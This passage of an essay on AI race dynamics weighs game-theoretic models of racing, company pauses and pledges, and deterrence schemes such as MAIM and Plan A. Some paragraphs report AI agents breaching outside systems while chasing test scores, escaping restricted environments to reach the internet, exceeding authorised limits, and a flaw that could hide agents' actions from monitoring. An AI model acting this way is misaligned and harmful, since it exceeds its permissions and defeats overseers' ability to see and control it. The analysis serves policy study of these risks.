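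Having more competitors can also make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, each races even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Both results add to the case for Aschenbrenner's single national project. But merging American companies would not remove competition from foreign rivals, and it might make them more hostile.

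### How large a lead has to be

The example can also test whether a lead makes a developer careful. Let e be 1, so that a developer values only its own safe success, and suppose that its rival is fast. The chances of winning are again invented:

| Leader's position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if fast | Value of care | Value of haste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
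| No lead | 20% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.35 | Fast |
| Modest lead | 50% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.56 | Fast |
| Large lead | 85% | 95% | 0.81 | 0.67 | Careful |

The leader does better by being careful only if it keeps at least 74 per cent of the chance of winning that it would have by rushing (0.70 ÷ 0.95). With the modest lead, it would keep 63 per cent, so it rushes and the chance of disaster stays at 30 per cent, as with no lead. With the large lead, it is careful and the chance of disaster falls to about 9 per cent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes safer gradually because it can choose any level of safety. A decision such as whether to stop a training run is closer to all or nothing, so a lead may have little effect until it is large.

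Real companies can also slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, within a range from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' maximum. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

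A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing (advancing no faster than safety does) can be an equilibrium. Above (1 − g)α, both firms racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

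In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both. If g were 0.9, the boundaries would be 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that kept to the pace of safety research would give up much less growth.

A leader in this model may pause if safety is not too far behind. But the follower keeps racing until it draws level, so the leader gives up its lead for good. It accepts this only because it expects the follower to slow down afterwards. If the follower would always race, the leader prefers to race too. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing is worth 0.3448, only 1.5 per cent more. When safety is far behind and the danger is greatest, the leader races whatever it expects the follower to do, because it would lose too much by waiting.

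Aschenbrenner wants the leader to use part of its lead for safety work and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if the leader is willing to let the other firm catch up. The model's firms cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it, but a real leader might be able to. If it could do six months' worth of safety work in two, it might keep most of its lead. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build the lead leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

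Secrecy makes restraint harder because, if firms can see only each other's released models, one can race in private for some time before the other notices. A firm that races at full speed while its rival advances at speed g gains (1 − g)L over a hidden period of length L. When the hazard is in the middle range and stays below (1 − g)α however far the firms get ahead of safety, they can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. A longer hidden period makes cheating worthwhile, because the cheating firm keeps its extra lead after its rival finds out.

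Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. Both firms may race until disaster is certain when monitoring is very noisy, but they eventually stop when monitoring is precise, although each would prefer the other to stop first. If the firms have little faith in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

A leader could instead use its lead to bargain for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

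### The measured gaps

Leads among American companies are small and change hands quickly. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same top score of 53. Later that month, the firm's page for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, listed a score of 58.

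The gap between countries is larger. Xiaomi claimed that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). That would put a leading Chinese model about 12 points behind the best American one.

A lead in points does not translate directly into a lead in time. 1a3orn's estimate that America leads China by eight months is more useful for strategy, though less certain. These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. A company with a much better unreleased model could be further ahead than its public score suggests, or about to lose its place without knowing it.

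An American company might be months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. If companies set their pace by their closest rival, a national lead doesn't make any of them careful unless they can slow down together.

### What companies gave up

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the models quite well, because a company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping, and a rival that keeps going takes its place. But with leads as short as those in September, the new condition would rarely require Anthropic to pause.

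Companies stopped some work in 2026, even without large leads. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a test of hacking ability. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted frontier training by 18 August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a narrower pause. It lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended for deployment, while the largest planned run waited until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

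Anthropic made a similar move after some of its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both companies acted after failures of their own, so we can't tell whether either was responding to the other's restraint.

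OpenAI paused again in September, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

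OpenAI lost time to both pauses. Together they lasted about 25 days, or roughly a tenth of an eight-month lead, although neither stopped all of its work. A short pause could hurt OpenAI more against an American rival. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic must have trained the model earlier, so the launch isn't evidence that it sped up to exploit the pause, but Anthropic clearly didn't delay the release to match OpenAI's pause.

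Cancelling a product is probably a better sign of restraint. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI gave up income and publicity while its rivals were close behind. It also had selfish reasons to cancel, since a product that attacked its customers' systems could cost it more than a delay.

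Outsiders could check only part of this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training more than three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

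These pauses show that a developer without a secure lead will stop for a few weeks after a frightening incident. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for six months because someone predicted a danger. The incidents gave OpenAI specific faults to repair, whereas nobody can say in advance when researchers will solve alignment.

### What companies promised

A pledge requires less of a company than a pause does, and more companies have joined in. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The statement says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. TheZvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open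 Letter* that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The signatures show that people at rival companies share a concern, but signing didn't require their employers to give anything up.

Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal whether or not others followed. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but agreeing with the essay does not commit him to admitting outside evaluators.

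This is the clearest case of one company's promise leading another to make the same one. The promise concerns openness, and neither company agreed to train more slowly. But Fudenberg and Koh single out embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the time that cheating stays hidden, which would make it less attractive. The pledge could therefore make a later agreement on speed easier to keep, but only if the evaluators could see unreleased models and quickly tell the other company when training sped up. Evaluators who had to keep that information secret could still improve safety within the company, but could not reassure its rivals.

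The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could check that a company has the controls it promised, but none of these measures requires a company to stop or limits its speed. The companies will have some administrative costs, but these are tiny compared with what they would lose by giving up a lead.

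Companies can have mixed motives for supporting restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A leading company might sincerely fear a disaster and also welcome rules that are expensive for smaller competitors. We can judge a company's promise better by what it would lose by keeping it than by how much concern its chief executive expresses.

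### Tests across changes of leader

Because the lead changes hands so often, researchers could test whether holding it makes companies more careful. Each company would report to outside evaluators every month what share of its compute it used for safety research, how long it tested each model before release, and what its best unreleased model could do. If leads encourage care, a company should raise its safety share and test for longer when it moves ahead, then cut back on both when it falls behind. Researchers would have to allow for incidents and new funding, which also affect these choices, and would need to see several changes of leader before they could trust the pattern.

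A pledge needs a different test. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to cap their training compute for three months, with evaluators at each company confirming to the other that it was keeping to the cap. If both complied while Google and Meta continued as before, that would be strong evidence that a promise can restrain companies even when it puts them at a disadvantage. If either broke the cap as soon as a competitor released a better model, the other promises would be much less credible.

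Evaluators should also record what rivals do the next time a company pauses alone. If the rivals slow their training, or at least don't speed it up, the race is probably not a prisoner's dilemma. If they speed up, they might be in one, or they might doubt that the pause is real. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether rivals still speed up when evaluators have confirmed the pause.

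## Whether threats and openness would stop a state from breaking away

A company that speeds up while its rival pauses breaks no agreement and faces no penalty. MAIM and Plan A would each create a penalty for states. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's bid for dominance. Under MACD, the threat behind Plan A, each side can destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal. Plan A also makes companies publish their research, so a government or company has less to gain by working in secret.

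### A test for incentive mechanisms

Six questions help to show whether an arrangement of this kind would work:

1. Would the other side see a breach soon enough to act?
2. Do both sides know what counts as a breach?
3. Can the punisher carry out the penalty, and would it stop the breach?
4. Would the punisher still want to carry it out when the time came?
5. Is a state that keeps to the limit safe from the others?
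6. Does the arrangement give anyone a new reason to strike or cheat?

Suppose two villages fish the same lake, and each threatens to poison it if the other takes more than its share. They can count each other's catch, the limit is a number, and poison is cheap. The threat still fails on the fourth question, because a village whose neighbour has taken extra fish would rather tolerate it than have no fish. If one village also has a second lake, the threat fails on the sixth question too, since that village might poison the shared lake to ruin its neighbour.

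David Abecassis of MIRI applied a similar checklist to MAIM, with seven conditions based on deterrence research. Most overlap with the first four questions. He adds that nobody should be able to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, that the penalty should outweigh the gain, and that the threatened state should respond to costs. He leaves out the last two questions, although he recommends research into assurances and shared benefits.

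The table sets out what each design offers on each question.

| Question | MAIM | MACD |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a breach | Spies, hackers and, if the rival agrees, inspectors | Auditors and monitoring devices in licensed data centres |
| Clear limit | Fully autonomous AI research is the main example, and talks would refine it | A ceiling on AI capabilities that the two governments raise together |
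| Penalty | Sabotage that starts small and can grow | Destruction of the data centres built since the deal |
| Willingness to punish | Fear of domination, and the option of cheap or anonymous attacks | Fear of an uncontrolled AI, which has to exceed the fear of losing one's own data centres |
| Safe restraint | States can carry on with ordinary uses of AI | Both sides stop at the same ceiling and keep some chips in reserve |
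| No new reasons to strike or cheat | Governments explain their intentions to one another | Whoever strikes loses its own data centres too |

### Seeing a breach in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM depends on nations observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its authors acknowledge.

Abecassis also found the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But to time the threat well, the state must already know what its rival is doing, which is what it wanted the inspections for. The only solution he sees is to threaten something other than the rival's dangerous projects, and states would resist that as blackmail.

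Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted their policy. They are right, but poor visibility matters more for a policy that relies on attacking a rival's projects, because a mistaken intelligence report is less serious for a government that only protects itself than for one that attacks because of it.

MACD starts from a better position, because both governments have agreed to admit inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that governments could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and could check work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require devices built only for verification, and a data centre that both sides trust to run checks without revealing secrets. Some other AI activities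 would probably be harder to verify, according to the report.

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts the basic logic of Plan A but sees three challenges for MACD, starting with detection. The world would have so much compute that a forbidden project might succeed within days, so inspectors who needed several days to find it could be too late. The cheating state could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that AIs everywhere should refuse to look for these weaknesses, but he admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring need to find them too.

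Inspectors who act quickly will also act on false alarms. Suppose a breach begins in one month out of a hundred, and the monitoring system catches 95 per cent of breaches and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the months without one. In 10,000 months, it would produce 95 real alarms and 99 false ones, so slightly more than half the alarms would be false. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the chance that a confirmed alarm was real to about 99 per cent, but it would take time.

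### Whether the limit is clear

Abecassis doubts that fully autonomous AI research can serve as a red line. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious moment to object. Developers also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after training. A line at full automation would leave very little distance between permitted work, such as AI that writes software on its own, and a decisive advantage.

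Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague limit can still influence behaviour. Many laws require people to act "reasonably" and work without listing every unreasonable act. Oscar Delaney gives a military example in his review of the debate (*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, December 2025). Nobody has specified what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot one down.

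The legal comparison leaves out the courts. Two companies that disagree about what is reasonable can ask a judge to decide, but the United States and China have no judge whom both would obey. The comparison with NATO is better, but Russia gains very little by flying a jet a mile further, while a developer might gain a great deal by automating a bit more of its research. The developer therefore has more reason to test the limit.

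Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited attacks can show a rival where the line is. This conflicts with their argument that sabotage can deter without attribution. They made that argument after Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney compared MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim might not know who had attacked it. The fear of failure may deter a state without attribution, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to explain a red line, because a company whose training run goes wrong might blame a rival state, a criminal or its own engineers.

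Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of compute. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, and a state that crossed the line would still be some way from superintelligence. But everyone would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Plan A keeps more of these benefits by letting AI advance up to an agreed ceiling, but the two governments would still have to agree on how to measure a model against it.

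### Whether the penalty would stop the breach

According to Abecassis, sabotage is more likely to delay an AI project than to end it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips spread across many buildings and run by different organisations would be hard to disable all at once.

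Abecassis has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies. In *Superintelligence Rising* and the exercise based on *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides down. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development in any game, though he says the sample is limited. If both sides lose about the same amount of time, sabotage also leaves the gap between them unchanged.

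In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state even if sabotage worked. They point out that the state would lose its programme whether it obeyed the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it may have little to lose by trying.

This objection is strongest when an attempt costs little. In the earlier model, where dominance was worth 10 and an attempt cost 2, sabotage had to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time to deter an attempt. But companies already buy most of the chips for commercial reasons. If an attempt adds only 0.3 to what they would spend anyway, the required success rate rises to more than 97 per cent.

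Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tried anyway would have to pay for protection and would risk stronger attacks. Abecassis distinguishes denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from punishment, which hurts the state in other ways even if the attempt succeeds. He thinks MAIM would need to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Delaney gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his own definitions, the first two steps already include that delay, so the chance of it is 42 per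 cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. A government might consider the delay useful, but deterrence would succeed only if the United States backed down.

Under MACD the penalty is more severe, but the punisher would have very little time to apply it. Davidson's second challenge is that the cheating state could prepare to defend its data centres and interfere with the shutdown system. He suggests that neither country should have armed forces near its own data centres or the countries that host them. The cheating state might also copy its models and research to a safe place before the strike. If its chip factories and robots survived, it could rebuild quickly, so the punisher would have to destroy those too.

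The host countries might not cooperate either. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Their governments would probably demand a say before anyone built a target on their territory, let alone bombed it.

### The punisher's choice

Davidson's third challenge, which concerns him most, is whether the injured side would choose to strike. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because the United States and Russia each hold back for fear that the other would strike in return. If China and the United States reasoned the same way under MACD, each would leave the other's data centres alone to protect its own. A breach would then go unpunished, whereas Plan A needs breaches to be punished.

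If the United States breaks the deal, China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or join the race and keep its data centres. Destroying America's would leave each country with only the chips it had put in reserve. China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, so this would not help it win the race. A Chinese leader would choose destruction only if they believed that stopping the race was worth both the economic damage and a much weaker position afterwards.

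In an example with invented numbers, the punisher would lose 100 in a disaster and 60 by retaliating. Let q be the chance of disaster if the punisher doesn't retaliate, and h the chance that retaliation halts the breach. The punisher's expected loss is 100q if it holds back and 60 + 100q(1 − h) if it retaliates, because the breach may continue anyway. Retaliation is better only if 100qh is greater than 60, or q is greater than 0.6/h. The last two rows of the table use a form of retaliation that does the punisher much less harm.

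| Cost of retaliation | Chance that it halts the breach | How sure of disaster the punisher must be |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 67% |
| 60 | 70% | 86% |
| 60 | 50% | No degree of belief is enough |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |

At 50 per cent, even a leader who was certain of disaster would not retaliate, because retaliation would prevent an expected loss of 50 while causing a loss of 60. At 70 per cent, the leader would retaliate only if at least 86 per cent sure that the breach is real and would lead to disaster. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of each is only 81 per cent sure of both, and so would not retaliate.

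Beliefs can also change while a deal is in force. A president convinced of the danger might sign the deal, and an unconvinced successor might have to decide whether to carry out the threat. Even a few days of argument could decide the outcome, and Davidson expects companies to lobby against destroying most of the physical economy far harder than Nvidia lobbied against export controls on its chips.

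The last two rows are closer to the early steps of MAIM. A government would lose little by launching a secret cyberattack, so it might do so on fairly weak evidence, but the attack may also do little to stop a determined project. Missiles might do more, but the losses from attacking a nuclear-armed country could easily exceed 60. MAIM's threats therefore become less believable as the attacks become more effective.

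A threat can deter a state even if retaliation is not certain. On the scale of the earlier model, dominance is worth 10, making an attempt subtracts 2, and losing the data centres subtracts 6. Let p be the chance that the rival retaliates, and suppose again that retaliation halts the breach 70 per cent of the time. Breaking the deal is worthwhile if 10(1 − 0.7p) is greater than 2 + 6p, which is true when p is below about 62 per cent. If retaliation only disrupted the project and did no other damage, the attempt would be worthwhile even if retaliation were certain, because 10 × 0.3 is more than 2. MACD can therefore deter a state that MAIM's milder attacks could not, if the state thinks its rival will probably retaliate.

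Davidson suggests making retaliation more certain by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. This would prevent a leader from losing courage, but a false alarm would then destroy much of the world economy, and in the example above about half of all first alarms were false. The proposal would also be hard to reconcile with the understanding, announced by Bessent after the Shenzhen summit, that humans should remain involved in major military operations.

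A milder penalty might be more practical. For a week, the rival could stop sending one data centre the "continue" messages that Plan A's chips need. If the rival lost 5 by doing this and had a 50 per cent chance of halting the breach, it would need to be only 10 per cent sure that the breach would otherwise lead to disaster. But a state that had prepared for a rapid breakout might have found a way round the shutdown system, so the larger threat would still be necessary.

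### Whether restraint is safe

A state will be reluctant to stop if it thinks stopping will leave it at its rival's mercy. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government after gaining a decisive advantage. An ordinary promise would be worth little, because nobody could enforce it by then. The United States could instead build the promise into its AI systems, so that they refused to help overthrow foreign governments and blocked attempts to create an AI without the same rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

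He is more hopeful about restraint on both sides. A Chinese government frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it safer for the United States to stop. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he expects the United States would escalate.

Rehman and colleagues call MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive", and warn that a state might attack too early because it had poor information about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the coercer. They may be right about who would be to blame, but a war can begin when both sides think they are defending themselves. An American president who believed a project was purely defensive would see an attack on it as aggression.

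Two of the RAND critics have since written about alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to discourage conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Their strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. For example, a country whose missile submarines could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first in a crisis.

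This advice conflicts with MAIM, which asks states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might even choose not to have the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and would not need to use missiles. Resilience protects a state whether or not it has kept its word. Someone who mainly fears an unprovoked attack will therefore prefer Frelinger and Mueller's approach, while someone who mainly fears an unstoppable breakout will prefer to leave projects vulnerable.

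### New reasons to strike

MACD gives a state reason to attack even when nobody has broken the deal. If both sides' data centres were destroyed, the reserve chips would restore America's large lead in compute, so an American president who cared mainly about staying ahead could gain from attacking. The United States would also find it easier than China to punish a real breach, which makes its threat more credible than China's.

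In the exchange with the AI Futures Project, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raises the opposite danger. If China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, China could start the destruction on purpose and come out ahead. Chinese leaders, in turn, might worry that an unstable American president would start it on a whim. It isn't clear whether the reserve chips or the wider economy would matter more, but both governments would have to consider the possibility of deliberate destruction before signing.

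More countries would make the problem harder. If Europe caught up with the United States and China, it would presumably put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer stop a European project alone and would have to trust China to do its share. Davidson warns that China and Europe could even break the deal together.

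MAIM has similar problems. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They see this as a reason to keep data centres vulnerable, but it also means that better security against theft could provoke an attack, as Katzke and Futerman warned.

### Making secrecy less valuable

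Unlike a threat, publishing research reduces what a state or company gains by racing. Suppose a new training method is worth 10 a month to the company that discovers it while no one else has it. The discovery is worth 80 if the company can keep it secret for eight months, but only 10 if it has to publish within a month, which gives the company much less reason to cut corners to get there first. Nobody has to destroy anything, so the arrangement doesn't depend on a leader's courage in a crisis.

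According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, publication would also make the agreement easier to enforce, because inspectors and rival companies would know what work to expect in each data centre.

The rule has less effect on a secret project, which could read everyone else's research and publish none of its own. Davidson points out that such a project could also use methods that regulators had banned, because companies would have published the details before the ban. Publication therefore reduces the reward for making a discovery but can increase the reward for using one illegally. The deal still depends on finding hidden chips and monitoring known ones.

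If the American and Chinese governments shared research only with each other, they would keep it from everyone else but would have to trust each other more. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the reader who warned that each government could secretly run a very efficient algorithm added that the deal would then survive only if fear of losing control kept both from doing so. The reader called this a "significantly higher bar" than the level of concern needed to sign the deal.

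Full publication would let many more people misuse such an algorithm, but it would also let many more people warn about it. Which matters more depends largely on how much compute a dangerous method needs. Publication is fairly safe if the method needs a giant data centre, because inspectors can watch those. But if it runs on a few hundred chips, inspectors probably can't find everyone who tries it.

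### The missing procedure for disputes

Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, which is more dangerous when the last resort is destroying data centres. 1a3orn compares the result to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A contest of bargaining power also doesn't ensure a wise outcome, although the scenario's governments usually choose what its authors consider the safe option.

The missing procedure could also stop a government from signing. 1a3orn imagines an official in Beijing or Washington who sees the danger of a rival's AI taking over as vague and uncertain, but is certain that the deal would let the rival cripple their country's economy from the day it took effect.

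Kokotajlo replies that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. This answers whether Plan A is better than an unregulated race, but not why a cautious government would agree to become so vulnerable or how it could stop a dispute from escalating.

1a3orn then added another objection, which Kokotajlo's earlier reply does not address. In the nuclear case, radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. An AI breach has no equally clear signal. 1a3orn asks readers to imagine that the only evidence of a launch was the opinion of a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. A government in that position would be slower to respond to a real attack and would have more reason to suspect that any strike against it had some other motive.

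A dispute procedure could help even if it didn't decide who was right. For example, the two governments could agree to pause disputed work for 30 days while inspectors from both countries examine it. If the inspectors disagreed, the complaining side could shut down one data centre for a limited time. Either side might use complaints to hold up its rival, so the agreement would need to limit how many each could make. It would also need a faster route for suspected breakouts, since 30 days would be far too long.

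MAIM, by contrast, has an escalation ladder with many steps between a complaint and a war, but no agreed inspectors or standards of evidence unless the two sides negotiate them. A combined arrangement could use Plan A's inspections to establish what happened, then respond with a ladder of small, reversible penalties.

### What exercises and trials could settle

Engineers can test detection without waiting for a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, proposes hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. There, one team could try to run forbidden training while another monitored it. The organisers should publish how many attempts the monitors caught, how quickly they caught them and how often they raised a false alarm, but keep any successful method secret. If monitors caught nearly every attempt within hours, Davidson's first challenge would be much weaker, but if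 they needed a week, MACD would probably be too slow for the kind of breakout he fears.

A trial could also test the mildest penalty. The two countries could each fit one ordinary data centre with chips that need the other's permission to run, then measure how quickly and reliably each could switch off the other's chips. The same team of attackers could try to keep the chips running.

Willingness to retaliate is harder to test. In an exercise, former officials could play the leaders of both countries and receive an alarm that might be false. The organisers would vary the chance that retaliation would work and how much each side would lose. Before the players chose whether to retaliate, the organisers would ask how sure they were of disaster. If most players refused even when they were 90 per cent sure and retaliation had a 90 per cent chance of working, real leaders would be unlikely to be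 more willing, because they would have a real economy to lose. For the same reason, if most players did retaliate, that would be weaker evidence that real leaders would.

American and Chinese officials could test whether their red lines are clear by separately reading descriptions of twenty imaginary AI projects and marking those that would justify sabotage. Close agreement would support the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that governments can clarify vague limits through talks. If the lists had little in common, each side would be likely to cross the other's line without realising it. The dialogue that the two governments began in September 2026 would suit this test, and neither side would have to reveal what its own laboratories were doing.

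## What follows if an intervention works at first

An intervention that works at first can still do harm, because people change their plans once they rely on it. Suppose a town builds a levee along its river. The levee keeps out ordinary floods, so insurers cut their premiums and builders put up houses on the low ground. Before the levee, a flood destroyed 50 houses one year in ten. The levee fails only one year in two hundred, but when it does, the flood destroys the 1,000 houses now behind it. The town still loses an average of five houses a year, but each destructive flood is now 20 times as damaging.

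Restraints on AI can also work at first and cause problems later. Plan A would let computing power accumulate while an agreement is in force. Export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and a system for detecting forbidden training could also let governments read what people tell their AI.

### Tracing the consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton attributed unanticipated effects partly to ignorance and error, and partly to people wanting the immediate result so much that they don't consider later ones. Jerome Glenn's futures wheel, from the early 1970s, is a diagram for tracing indirect effects. The user writes a change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in a further ring. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *System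 Effects* (1997) that when actors respond to one another, we can't predict the outcome by adding up what each of them intends.

These ideas combine with the search for best replies into five steps:

1. Fix the baseline, which is what would happen over the same years without the measure.
2. List who gains and who loses from the first effect.
3. Find each one's best reply, including ways to get round the measure without breaking it.
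4. Ask what accumulates while the measure holds.
5. Suppose the measure fails in five or ten years, and compare that world with the baseline.

Whether a levee is judged to help can depend entirely on the baseline, which is where people would have built without it. The levee protects people who would have built on the low ground anyway, but it draws people into danger if they would otherwise have built on the hill.

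Chains of consequences soon become guesswork. If each link has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, a chain of three links has a 34 per cent chance of happening in full, and a chain of five has a 17 per cent chance. A reader should keep a link only if they can say who would respond, what the responder would gain, and what an observer would see if it happened. They should also end the chain where the opposite consequence looks equally likely.

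### The compute that builds up under Plan A

Plan A holds back software while the number of chips keeps growing. This creates a compute overhang, computing power that accumulates unused for some purpose, so progress is sudden once the restraint ends. The World Wide Web similarly spread quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

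Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and estimates how much it would speed up an intelligence explosion. He takes his growth rates from a supplement to Plan A. In it, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, for a total of 2.1, or roughly 100-fold. It then grows by 0.7 in the next year and about 0.2 a year for six years, which adds 1.9, or roughly another 100-fold, by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

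| When the deal breaks down | Growth in compute since 2030 | How much faster | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 5² = 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5⁴ = 625 times | About 14 hours |

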